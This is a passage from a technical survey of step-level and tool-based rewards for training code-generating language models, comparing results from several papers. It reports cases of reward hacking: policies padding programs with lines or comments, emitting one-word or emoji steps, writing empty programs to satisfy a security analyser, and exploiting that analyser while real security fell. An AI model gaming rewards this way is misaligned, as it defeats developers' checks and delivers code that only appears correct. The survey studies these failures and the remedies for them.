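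Misses can also accumulate during a search. Suppose the success rates after lines 5, 8 and 9 are 30, 10 and 5 percent, falling as fewer chances remain to fix the problem. Across repeated runs with the same program and policy, the search then places the failure at line 10 in 56 percent of runs, at line 9 in 31 percent, and at line 8 or earlier in about 12 percent. Weak tests cause the opposite error, because a wrong completion that passes makes its prefix look good.

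Dai and colleagues give an example in which a miss seems likely. The task is to find the shortest string that does not occur inside any of a list of passwords, with ties broken alphabetically. The model's program defines a correct helper function and then a second function, which begins with a header and the line `password = "a"`. The search labelled everything from the header on as −1. But a header with no arguments barely restricts the rest of the program, so a correct completion was probably still possible and the policy failed to find one in 20 attempts.

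The trained scorer, which had not seen this program, gave the header +0.87 and the next line +0.93. Its score dropped to −0.69 at the following line, a condition that really is wrong. Training on many programs can average out errors in individual labels, so a scorer can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. But this is a single example, and averaging won't remove an error that the policy makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues included label correction in FunPRM to deal with the same kind of noise.

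### Training a policy with line scores

Wang and colleagues used line scores only to select programs, whereas Dai and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance, used them to train the model that writes the programs. They used about 30,000 coding problems with unit tests and two models of similar size, the public Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's Doubao-Lite.

They first trained each model with PPO and a binary test reward. They then took copies of the policy from four points spread over this baseline run and used each to generate several programs per problem (five for Qwen), so the labels covered programs from different stages of learning. They labelled the lines using the binary search with K = 20. Finally, they initialized the PRM from the baseline run's value network and trained it to predict the labels by minimizing squared error.

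Dai and colleagues then trained the policies again, using the PRM in two ways. The first added a small reward at the end of each line. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, the total for a program was

reward = test result + λ × average line score

where λ was 0.25 for a program that failed and 0.025 for one that passed. Line scores run from about −1 to +1, so a failed program could get at most about 0.25 and a correct one at least about 0.975. No amount of praise for its lines could make a wrong program worth more than a right one.

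If the PRM reproduced the labels from the search above, `longest_run` would have an average line score of 0.8 and a reward of 0.2. A program that went irreparably wrong at line 5 of 10 would have an average of −0.2 and a reward of −0.05. The policy can therefore learn something from two failed programs that would get the same binary reward. But the update would also encourage the first nine lines of `longest_run`, including the misplaced line 7, and discourage only `return best`.

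The second method initialized PPO's value function from the PRM, so the function could already predict to some extent which unfinished programs tend to lead to working ones.

The table gives pass@1 in percent for each combination.

| Use of the PRM | Qwen, HumanEval | Qwen, MBPP | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Doubao, HumanEval | Doubao, MBPP | Doubao, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
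| Line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Value function | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using both was best in five of the six columns, and no use of the PRM did worse than the baseline. For Qwen on LiveCodeBench, the PRM added 2.6 points, as much as ordinary PPO had added to the model's initial score of 24.9. For Doubao-Lite, the PRM added 1.6 points to PPO's gain of 4.7. A single score on this benchmark's 612 problems has a sampling error of up to about 1.8 points, although comparing models on the same problems reduces it. Dai and colleagues also do not report the spread across repeated training runs, so the consistency of the pattern is better evidence than any one difference.

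Some of the gain from 27.5 to 29.6 in the value-function results may come from earlier training rather than from the step labels. The PRM began as the value network from a complete baseline run, so the policies in these runs started with a value function that was already extensively trained. The published comparison has no run that starts from the baseline's value network without the completion labels, so it can't separate the two effects.

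The gains were mostly on easy and medium problems. Qwen's score on LiveCodeBench's easy problems rose from 60.9 to 66.3 percent when it used the PRM both ways, while its score on hard ones moved from 1.4 to 1.7. Doubao-Lite improved from 7.2 to 12.0 on medium problems and stayed level on hard ones. Line scores are supposed to help most on problems the policy cannot yet solve, but there is little sign of that in these results. On the training problems, however, Doubao-Lite trained with both methods solved nearly 4 percent more within 30 attempts than the baseline did. This suggests that the line scores led the policy to new solutions, at least for problems it was practising on.

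### Choosing which labels to use

More labels did not always help. Dai and colleagues trained Doubao-Lite with PRMs based on four selections of the labelled programs:

| Programs used to train the PRM | Number | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 838,000 | 26.9 |
| All except problems where every program was beyond rescue | 630,000 | 27.8 |
| Only problems with mixed results | 485,000 | 26.9 |
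| Only failed programs with a prefix that could be completed | 352,000 | 29.8 |

The baseline without a PRM scored 28.2, so three of the four selections made the policy worse. Only the smallest set helped.

In the successful set, every program contains a change from +1 to −1, and the PRM has to learn what distinguishes the lines on either side. A program that passes has +1 on all its code, and one for which the search finds no passing completion has −1 throughout. The PRM can predict these uniform labels from the difficulty of the problem while making little use of the code. Programs labelled −1 throughout are especially misleading, because if the policy can't solve a problem, even `def longest_run(xs):` gets −1, although any correct solution would begin with it. These programs help explain why −1 accounts for 44 percent of the labels in the full set but 13 percent in the smallest set.

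The comparison used LiveCodeBench, as the main results do, and the winning score of 29.8 is the one in the main table. Doubao-Lite's score is therefore the best of four attempts on the test problems and probably a little too high. The Qwen result is more convincing because that experiment took its rule for choosing programs from the Doubao-Lite work. Within a given selection rule, the policy's score rose as the number of labelled programs per problem grew.

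### Earning reward with extra lines and comments

In the first version of the line reward, Dai and colleagues added the PRM's scores together. Each line with a positive score increased the total, so the policy could raise its reward by writing more lines, for example by splitting one statement into three.

As a first remedy, the researchers divided the total score by the number of lines, which is why the formula above contains an average. The policy could still raise that average by writing comments, which are easier to produce than correct code and cannot break anything. Ten comments with a score of +1 each would raise the average for longest_run from 0.8 to 0.9. The researchers then retrained the PRM with a neutral label of 0 for comment lines, so the same ten comments would lower the average to 0.4.

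Dai and colleagues regard the incentive as gone, but a small one remains, because neutral lines bring a program's average closer to zero when it is negative. Ten comments would raise the average of the program that failed at line 5 from −0.2 to −0.1. In a good program, however, useful comments now lower the reward. That could be a disadvantage for models that plan in comments, where Liu and colleagues found most of their model's uncertain choices.

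The same problem appeared in a more extreme form in mathematics. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model with PPO and added a process reward for each step to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to produce long series of correct but pointless steps, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. It was less accurate than a model rewarded only for correct answers.

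Gao and colleagues also tested various rewards on artificially padded solutions. Even when the reward was divided by length, a solution padded with enough repetitions of its last sentence scored higher than the original. A policy that writes code could presumably exploit an average in the same way, by repeating whatever kind of line scores best.

They propose two alternatives. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can lower the total reward but never raise it. The other uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps as the reward, an idea related to reward shaping. Intermediate scores then largely cancel, and the total stays bounded however many steps the model adds. Both made training more stable in their experiments.

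### Longer programs benefit more

Dai and colleagues also compared policies trained with and without the PRM at different response lengths. The PRM consistently improved results for responses longer than about 100 tokens, but its effect on shorter ones was neutral or slightly negative. Their explanation is that the policy has already explored short problems thoroughly, so the line scores act like a biased estimate of a result the tests already provide. In a longer program, the test result comes many decisions after the one that mattered, so line scores along the way are more useful.

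This fits the reasoning behind line scores, but the two policies may write responses of different lengths to the same problem, so within each length group they may be compared on different problems. Grouping the problems by the length of a reference solution would avoid this. By either measure, longest_run, at around 100 tokens, is close to the point where the benefit begins.

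## Labelling a step by altering a correct program

Completion labels require many generated programs, and the binary search often places the failure well after the decision that led to it. Mutation labels start instead from a program that already works. To make one, a system:

1. takes a reference solution and divides it into lines or blocks;
2. rewrites one of them and keeps the rest;
3. runs the tests, and gives the rewritten step a positive label if they all pass and a negative one otherwise.

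If a correct program fails after one step is rewritten, that step is responsible, because nothing else has changed. Each label takes one rewrite and one round of testing, whereas Dai and colleagues allowed up to 20 completions per prefix. However, the method needs a reference solution for every problem.

A completion label estimates whether a model can still rescue a prefix. A mutation label records whether a step fits one particular solution, and the results can differ. Here is a corrected longest_run, with changes to lines 2 and 10:

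```
 1  def longest_run(xs):
 2      best = 1
 3      cur = 1
 4      for i in range(1, len(xs)):
 5          if xs[i] == xs[i-1]:
 6              cur += 1
 7              best = max(best, cur)
 8          else:
 9              cur = 1
10      return best if xs else 0
```

Suppose a rewrite turns line 2 back into `best = 0`. The program then returns 0 for [1,2,3], so the step gets a negative mutation label. Its completion label would be positive, since a later line such as `return max(best, cur) if xs else 0` can still correct the result. The mutation label depends on which correct program the system started from. If the reference solution had ended with that return line, it would have included `best = 0`, and the step's mutation label would have been positive.

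The label also depends on the tests. Changing line 7 to `best = cur` makes the function return the length of the last run of two or more items, not the longest. The altered program still gives the right answer for [1,1,2], [3,3,3], [1,2,3], a list of one item and an empty list, but it returns 2 instead of 3 for [1,1,1,2,2]. Unless the tests include a case like this, the altered line gets a positive label despite the bug.

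### From swapped operators to rewritten code

Software engineers have long planted faults in programs to check whether the tests catch them, and *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses altered programs to reward agents for writing good tests. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used the technique to label steps in *Let's reward step by step*. They parsed MBPP solutions into syntax trees, which represent the nested structure of a program, and changed individual operators. They labelled original steps positive, changes that broke the program negative, and changes that passed the tests neutral. The neutral label is a sensible precaution given cases like `best = cur`.

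Ma and colleagues used the resulting scorer to guide a search while the model was writing code. On HumanEval, this raised the share of problems solved from 36.6 to 41.5 percent in one comparison (about eight problems) and from 41.5 to 44.5 percent in another (about five).

Mechanical changes of this kind are still in use. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) produced 7,358 faulty programs from MBPP solutions by swapping operators, shifting constants and indices by one, and dropping conditions. These faults are not always easy to recognise. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters correctly identified 66 percent of the faulty programs and 80 percent of the correct ones. But swapping an operator will rarely reproduce an error caused by misreading the problem or choosing a bad algorithm.

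### How PRLCoder makes its labels

PRLCoder, a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues, replaces the mechanical changes with rewrites by a language model. A teacher model (DeepSeek-R1) rewrites each line or block of a reference solution in two ways. A mutation is supposed to change what the code does, and a refactoring is supposed to preserve it. A rewrite that passes the tests is labelled "chosen" and one that fails is labelled "rejected", regardless of which kind it was supposed to be. Every prefix of the original solution is also a chosen example.

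Ye and colleagues then mask everything after the labelled step. This makes the examples resemble the unfinished programs that a scorer has to judge during training, but it also hides the code that determined the label. The rejected example from the corrected longest_run would contain only the problem statement, the function header and `best = 0`. That line is wrong only in combination with the masked code, so nothing in the example indicates the error.

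The policy was DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, with 6.7 billion parameters, and the reward model had about 2 billion. The programming problems came from APPS+, a cleaned-up collection that *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced. Its solutions average 21.9 lines, and its problems average about three tests each. About half of the problems were available for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test.

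Ye and colleagues trained the policy in two ways. One used PPO with a PRM trained on the line labels. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, making the preferred one relatively more likely without a separate reward model. For a preferred step a and a rejected step b, DPO minimizes

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

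Here π is a step's probability under the policy, π₀ is its probability under the starting model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a is `best = 1` and b is `best = 0`, training shifts probability from b to a. Although `best = 0` could have worked, this does little damage because `best = 1` comes from a program that passes the tests.

The table gives pass@1 in percent on the APPS+ test problems, by difficulty.

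| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 48.2 | 19.3 | 4.0 | 29.1 |
| Basic outcome supervision | 53.1 | 18.7 | 5.7 | 30.8 |
| StepCoder | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |
| PRM with PPO, lines | 57.4 | 23.4 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| DPO, lines | 60.2 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 36.7 |
| DPO, blocks | 61.9 | 26.4 | 11.8 | 38.8 |

### Lines, blocks and an unreliable reward model

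The comparison between lines and blocks is the cleanest in the table, since both runs used DPO, the same starting model and the same source problems. The model trained on blocks solved about 39 more of the roughly 1,850 problems, a gain of 2.1 percentage points. The number and size of the training pairs must also have differed, and Ye and colleagues report only one result for each run, but the advantage appears at every level of difficulty. It also makes sense, because a whole loop body contains enough logic for a reader to see that it is wrong, while a line such as `best = 0` often does not.

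The PRM for PPO was right about 75 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would misjudge two or three lines of a ten-line program on average and score all ten correctly about 6 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute the errors to lines that hardly affect the result, which add noise to the training data, and to long prefixes, which make steps late in a program hard to judge. The masked remainder is probably another cause, because when the same opening is right for one solution and wrong for another, no scorer can be correct about both.

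The PPO reward does not correct these errors. Ye and colleagues defined it as the PRM's score at the end of each step, combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Unlike the reward Dai and colleagues used, it does not directly include the test result. Ye and colleagues also did not divide the scores by the number of steps, so the policy could gain from writing extra lines that score well. They did instruct the policy not to write comments, to keep these from interfering with training.

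### Did process supervision win?

The results from Ye and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that process supervision is better than outcome supervision. With PPO, the PRM scored 4.4 points higher than basic outcome supervision, whose reward model learned from rewritten versions of whole solutions. That baseline is weak, barely better than the starting model. The PRM also scored 3.5 points higher than the 31.7 percent that Dou and colleagues report for ordinary PPO with rewards from the tests.

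The PRM with PPO scored 0.9 points lower than StepCoder, which bases its reward on the finished program but starts from partly written solutions and excludes unexecuted code from the update. Only the DPO runs scored higher than StepCoder, and they changed the training algorithm as well as the source of supervision. Of the 3.6 points between the PRM with PPO and the best run, 1.5 came with the switch to DPO and 2.1 with the switch to blocks.

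StepCoder's score of 36.1 also comes from a different experiment. Ye and colleagues copied it from the original paper because the training code was not public. Both teams chose their test problems at random, apparently separately. They also generated programs differently, since Dou and colleagues sampled with a little randomness while Ye and colleagues always took the most likely token. The starting model scored almost the same in both papers (29.2 and 29.1 percent), so the test sets were probably about equally hard. Still, if the two sets are independent, block-level DPO's 2.7-point lead over StepCoder has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Line-level DPO's 0.6-point lead is well within that error.

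The paper's first version also reports less favourable results. Ye and colleagues used PPO to train a much smaller model, with 770 million parameters, on MBPP problems. Training with an outcome reward model gave a pass@1 of 20.1 percent, compared with 18.7 percent for line-level supervision. At pass@80, line-level supervision did better, with 63.8 percent compared with 57.9 percent. These figures come from just 100 test problems, but they suggest that the line scores preserved more variety in the programs without making a single attempt more reliable.

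### The missing DPO comparison

Ye and colleagues do not report training the same model with DPO on whole programs that pass or fail, which would separate the effect of step labels from that of DPO. *CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already applied DPO to code generation, using whole-program preferences. Ye and colleagues cite that paper but describe themselves as the first to bring DPO to code generation.

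Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the outcome-labelled experiment on the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, though with different problems. The model wrote eight programs for each problem, and the researchers paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Training on about 3,000 of these pairs raised the model's HumanEval score from 76.8 to 78.7 percent. PRLCoder's DPO version gained nearly the same amount, rising from 77.4 to 79.5. PRLCoder gained more on MBPP (5.4 points against 2.2), but the starting scores on that benchmark differ by ten points, so the two teams evidently ran it differently.

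DPO does not always help, either. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), outcome-labelled DPO lowered a 34-billion-parameter model's pass@5 on introductory problems from APPS, the collection behind APPS+, from 38.6 percent after ordinary fine-tuning to 34.2 percent. With PPO, the model reached 44.4 percent. PRLCoder's result therefore may not be due to DPO alone.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of local labels in *Focused-DPO*. They had a model write ten programs and a set of tests for each problem, then used the tests to pair correct programs with incorrect ones. They removed the code that both programs in a pair shared at the beginning and end, leaving a middle part that likely contained the error. Their version of DPO gives this middle part double weight and ignores the end of the incorrect program.

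Ordinary DPO raised DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct's HumanEval score from 77.4 to 78.7 percent, and the focused version raised it to 82.3. On LiveCodeBench, the score rose from 18.1 to 18.4 with ordinary DPO and to 19.7 with the focused version. The focused version beat ordinary DPO for all five models on all five benchmarks, which is good evidence that locating the difference helps when the algorithm stays nearly the same. However, the weight needs to be chosen carefully, because raising it from two to five left another model at 89.6 percent on HumanEval, below the 91.5 it scored before training.

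Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model could continue from each version of the middle part. It produced a correct program 90 percent of the time from the correct version and 3 percent from the incorrect one. With ten attempts, it reached a correct program from only 12 percent of the incorrect versions. For differences like these, mutation and completion labels would nearly always agree. But the researchers chose these pairs because their difference strongly affected the result, so disagreements are probably more common for single lines such as `best = 0`.

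### Artificial faults and a model's own mistakes

Focused-DPO learns from the policy's own errors, whereas PRLCoder learns from errors that another model introduced into reference solutions. These introduced errors are useful only if they resemble the policy's own. Ye and colleagues report that the two kinds overlap substantially, and they give examples of the same error appearing in both places. They give no counts, so the examples show that the teacher can imitate some of the policy's mistakes but not how many it misses. The improvement on LiveCodeBench, from 20.3 to 24.2 percent with DPO, is indirect evidence that the policy learned something useful from the introduced errors.

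Training examples written by a different model may work less well. When Miao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on pairs of programs from another model, its MBPP score fell from 74.3 to 73.5 percent, whereas pairs of its own programs had raised it to 76.5. But these pairs contained whole programs, and a preference about one step may transfer more easily. Nechnech and colleagues avoided part of the problem by placing functions written by the policy into the reference solution, so the faults were the policy's own.

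Changing one step of a correct program also tends to produce programs that are almost correct. When a policy uses the wrong algorithm, the error is instead spread over many lines that may each look reasonable. Because PRLCoder masks everything after the altered step, its rejected examples always consist of correct code followed by a single bad step. The PRM is therefore trained on little code that follows a mistake, although it has to score such code during PPO.

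Weak tests add mislabelled examples, because a faulty rewrite can pass all of them. Ye and colleagues noticed this in the MBPP experiment and had a language model write more tests to cover each path through the code. Even then, the reward model correctly classified 84 percent of the positive examples but only 65 percent of the negative ones, so it labelled about a third of the bad lines as good. For APPS+, which has about as few tests per problem as the original MBPP, they describe checking and correcting the reference solutions but not adding tests.

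## Compiler, type-checker and static-analysis messages as local rewards

Mutation labels require a reference solution and good tests. Compilers, type-checkers and static analysers can find some mistakes without either, because they analyse the code without running it on an input. Their messages usually include a location, so training code can penalize that part of the program.

| Tool | What it can detect | Location it reports |
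|---|---|---|
| Parser | Broken grammar, such as a missing colon | Where parsing failed, often just after the mistake |
| Linter | Undefined names, unused variables, unreachable code, poor style | Line and column |
| Type checker | Operations on incompatible types, wrong arguments | The expression where the types conflict |
| Security analyser | Risky calls, untrusted input reaching a database query | The risky call, sometimes with the path leading to it |

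The TypeScript compiler includes a type checker. Python checks little more than syntax before running a program, so developers need a separate tool to find undefined names and type errors in advance.

Developers use these messages to score the whole program, to penalize the tokens at the reported location, or to reject an invalid token while the model is generating code.

### A misspelled variable

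Suppose a model writes line 7 of the original longest_run as `best = max(best, curr)`. A linter reports that `curr` is undefined and gives the line and column. Running the program reveals the mistake only if the input contains two equal adjacent values. On [1,1,2] the program crashes at line 7, but on [1,2,3] that line never runs and the function returns 0, as before.

The training code then finds the tokens at the reported position. It can penalize `curr` alone or the whole line, but penalizing the whole line also discourages the correct `best = max(best,`.

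Correcting the spelling removes the message but leaves the real bug. The original function parses, defines every name it uses and combines only compatible types. It returns the wrong answer for [1,2,3], but none of these tools reports an error because none checks whether the function does what it is supposed to do.

### Penalties on the reported line

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, developed an early version of the location-based penalty for Python. They divided errors into three groups:

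- Undefined names, type errors, out-of-range indices and most other errors lead to a penalty on the reported line.
- Timeouts and runaway recursion lead to a penalty on the whole program, because no single line is clearly responsible.
- Indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes lead to no location-based penalty, because they have too many possible causes.

Most of these errors appear only when the program runs, so the test inputs partly determine which ones the method finds.

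Each penalized token gets −0.3 multiplied by T/n, where T is the number of tokens in the program and n is the number penalized. The misspelled line 7 has about 10 of the program's 100 tokens, so each of them gets −3. The total penalty is the same as if every token in the program got −0.3, but it all falls on line 7.

RLTF's main experiments evaluated a 770-million-parameter model on 5,000 test problems from APPS. Adding the location-based penalty to a reward for the overall result raised pass@1 from 1.37 to 1.41 percent, or about two problems, and pass@1000 from 18.3 to 19.3 percent, or about 50 problems. In a separate analysis of a larger model, the full method reduced the share of programs that crashed but increased the share that ran and failed the tests. Correcting a misspelling in longest_run would likewise let the program run but still fail its tests.

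The reported line may also be the wrong one to penalize. Suppose the model misspells the variable in line 3 instead, writing `curr = 1`, and uses `cur` everywhere else. On [1,1,2] the program crashes at line 6, `cur += 1`, so the penalty falls on a correct line.

*Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mypy, a Python type checker. The header of a temperature-conversion function declares its input as a string, and mypy reports errors on the lines that do arithmetic with the input, although the mistake is in the header.

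### Five rewards compared

A score for the whole program avoids the problem of location. Pylint, a Python linter, scores each program out of 10. By default, it adds up its messages, counting each error as five, divides the total by the number of statements, multiplies by 10 and subtracts the result from 10. If the program has nine statements and Pylint reports only that the file and the function `longest_run` lack docstrings, the score is 7.8. Misspelling `cur` lowers it to 2.2. Adding the two docstrings to the original program raises the score to 10 without fixing the bug.

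Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared this score with four other rewards. They trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, which start from masked tokens and fill them in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. The models wrote ten programs for each Python problem, and a variant of GRPO updated them using one of these rewards:

- **Format:** 1 if the output contains code that can be extracted, and 0 otherwise.
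- **Syntax:** 1 if the code parses, and 0 otherwise.
- **Static checking:** the Pylint score divided by 10, for code that parses.
- **Similarity:** how closely the program matches a reference solution, with 30 percent of the weight on its tokens and 70 percent on its syntax tree.
- **Tests:** the share of tests passed.

The table shows the results of training on the hardest problems. A benchmark problem counted as solved only if three sampled programs all passed.

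| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, MBPP | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, MBPP | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
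| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |

Static checking gave DiffuCoder its best score on all three benchmarks. It beat the test reward by 13.2 points on HumanEval but by less than one point on the other two. It also reduced the time per round of generation by about 9 percent because the system did not run tests.

The results for the format reward cast doubt on static checking's large lead on HumanEval. The format reward doesn't measure code quality, and it soon approached its maximum, leaving DiffuCoder little to learn from. Yet the model trained with it solved only about three fewer problems than the one trained with static checking. The lead is plausibly due to training on tests going badly in that run, rather than to the model learning much from Pylint. Ouyang and colleagues used one random seed and did not report the models' scores before this training, so the results cannot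 show whether static checking improved DiffuCoder or just did less damage. Dream-Coder scored half as much on LiveCodeBench when trained with static checking as it did with the format reward.

Combining rewards did not reliably help either. Adding other rewards to the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score from 14.9 to between 8.4 and 10.8, depending on the combination, but Dream-Coder improved from 3.6 to 11.1 with all five rewards. During training, the format and syntax rewards rose quickly while the test reward stayed low, so the total reward increased without a matching increase in working code.

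As with partial credit for tests, GRPO can turn small differences in Pylint scores into full-sized updates. Suppose eight versions of longest_run fail every test, and four of them have one more docstring than the rest. Those four score 8.9 and the others 7.8, but GRPO gives the four an advantage of +1.

### Clean code that does not work

Yao and colleagues used static analysis to make code safer and easier to maintain, as well as to help the model solve problems. In early experiments with a security analyser as the only reward, the model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. They therefore combined the analyser's result with the share of tests passed, and gave a reward of −1 to programs that did not run.

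They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on 519 APPS problems, where mypy checked the code.

| Model and reward | Passes tests (%) | Passes mypy (%) | Passes both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, before training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5B, tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.5B, mypy only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.5B, both | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 |
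| 7B, before training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 7B, tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 7B, mypy only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| 7B, both | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

With mypy as the only reward, the small model wrote code that passed the checker almost every time but lost most of its ability to solve problems. Adding mypy to the test reward helped the small model solve about 29 more problems but did not change how many the large model solved. The large model did learn to write code that passed the checker, which matters if developers want type annotations.

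Training with test rewards alone can also make code less secure. It raised the 7B model's pass rate on a set of database tasks from 64.7 to 87.1 percent, but reduced the share of its programs without a detected vulnerability from 88.2 to 5.9 percent. With both test and analyser rewards, the model's pass rate was 85.9 percent and the analyser found no vulnerabilities.

However, Yao and colleagues measured security with the same analyser that supplied the reward, so their results cannot show whether the model learned to evade it. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) checked for this using separate security tests. They trained 3B and 7B models with GRPO, giving equal weight to unit tests and a security reward. When Yao and colleagues' analyser supplied the security reward, the 3B model's training reward kept rising, but the share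 of its programs that were both correct and secure eventually fell. The model therefore exploited the analyser even though the reward included unit tests.

Analysers also make mistakes when no model is being trained against them. Le and colleagues found that CodeQL, a widely used security analyser, missed 66 percent of the insecure cases in their benchmark and flagged 18 percent of the secure ones. When an analyser's output is used as a reward, such errors give full reward to insecure code and penalize secure code.

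### Attempts to make the rewards harder to exploit

Le and colleagues replaced the analyser with attack scripts that run the program on hostile inputs. Their training reward penalizes a program only if fixed rules find evidence of a violation in the recorded run. With this reward, the 3B model produced correct and secure code 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent with the static analyser. For the 7B model, the rates were 68.7 and 57.1 percent. Averaging the two security rewards raised the rates to 57.3 percent for the 3B model and 70.9 percent for the 7B model, so the analyser contributed useful information when combined with evidence from real runs.

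*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses the problem of empty programs with less computation. It ties the security reward to how closely a program matches the length and structure of the model's original code. This discourages deleting the difficult parts but could also discourage repairs that need a different structure.

Another option is to count secondary rewards only when the tests pass. Masud and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which does this with a reward for the quality of the model's reasoning. If the same rule were applied to analyser messages, a program with no warnings would get no reward if it failed the tests. The rule would also remove the extra signal whenever every program in a group fails, which is when it would be most useful. It therefore suits developers who want working code to be cleaner or safer,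 but does little for problems the model cannot yet solve.

For agents that edit code over many steps, Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes rewarding changes in the number of messages. Leaving out terms for safe editing and for finding the right piece of code, the reward for a step is

reward = w × (messages before − messages after) − penalty for a failed tool call

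With w = 0.5, correcting `curr` to `cur` earns 0.5. An agent that introduces a misspelling and then corrects it gains nothing, because the two rewards cancel. But deleting line 7 also removes the message and earns the same 0.5. Zhang intends this reward to be added to one for completing the task, and the task reward would penalize the deletion if the tests covered that line.

### Rejecting invalid tokens

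Type-constrained decoding uses a checker while the model writes, and need not change the model. When the model proposes a token, the checker tests whether the program so far, including that token, could still be completed as a well-typed program. If not, the system sets the token's probability to zero and samples again.

Mündler, He and colleagues built such a checker for part of TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` requires text. The checker rejects the continuation `, 10)`, which is grammatical but has the wrong type. It accepts `.toString()`, which converts the number to text. In their experiments, 94 percent of compilation errors were type errors, so checking grammar alone would have prevented few of them.

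Across six models, the method reduced compilation errors by 75 percent on HumanEval and 52 percent on MBPP when the models wrote or translated programs. The improvement in working code was smaller. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent on HumanEval. Generation took about 40 to 50 percent longer.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested the same checker and found the opposite. At low temperature, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3 percent of HumanEval problems without constraints and 72.3 percent with them.

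The difference probably comes from when each team applied the checker. Mündler and colleagues used the constraints only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without them. Those programs were already wrong, so regenerating them could only help, and a second attempt without constraints might also have fixed some of them. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program, including those that would have been correct without them.

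The constraints do harm because the checker rejects some valid code. For instance, it does not allow a program to call a function defined further down. When one model started to call its own `isPalindrome` before defining it, the checker forced it to use the built-in `isNaN` instead, and the result compiled but was wrong. Without constraints, the smallest model wrote 4,231 programs that compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them. In a separate experiment with TOML, a configuration file format, a checker that accepted all valid files improved results by 2.5 percent for a 32B model and by up to 54 percent for a 2B one.

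Biagiola and colleagues also trained models with GRPO, using whether each program passed the TypeScript checker as the reward. In unconstrained generation, the share of HumanEval programs that passed the checker rose from 72 to 92 percent, but the 2B model's score on the benchmark's tests fell by 3.7 points. The 32B model's score stayed about the same.

### Where the messages still help

Tool messages, like test results, give GRPO no training signal when every program in a group gets the same score. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the security analyser Bandit found nothing wrong with any program in a pilot evaluation.

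Compiler messages have a similar limit with strong models. If 98 percent of a model's programs compile and the errors are spread evenly over problems, all eight programs in a group compile 85 percent of the time. The messages are more informative in languages with strict rules or little training data. Mündler and colleagues cite tests on difficult Rust problems where 18 to 39 percent of programs by three leading models failed to compile. They also cite failure rates of 40 to 60 percent for OCaml and Haskell, at which fewer than 2 percent of groups would have identical results. But the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer such errors.

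Even for weak models, most failures produce no compiler message. In the low-temperature TypeScript experiments by Biagiola and colleagues, 64.3 percent of the 2B model's unconstrained HumanEval programs failed, but only 8.2 percent did not compile. For the 32B model, the figures were 17.7 and 1.9 percent. For both models, nearly nine out of ten failing programs compiled and, like longest_run, failed only when run.

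## Using runtime states to find where a program first goes wrong

Running a program can reveal mistakes that linters and type checkers miss. An execution trace records the statements that ran, in order, and the values they produced. The values of all variables at one moment make up the program state, so a trace is also a sequence of states.

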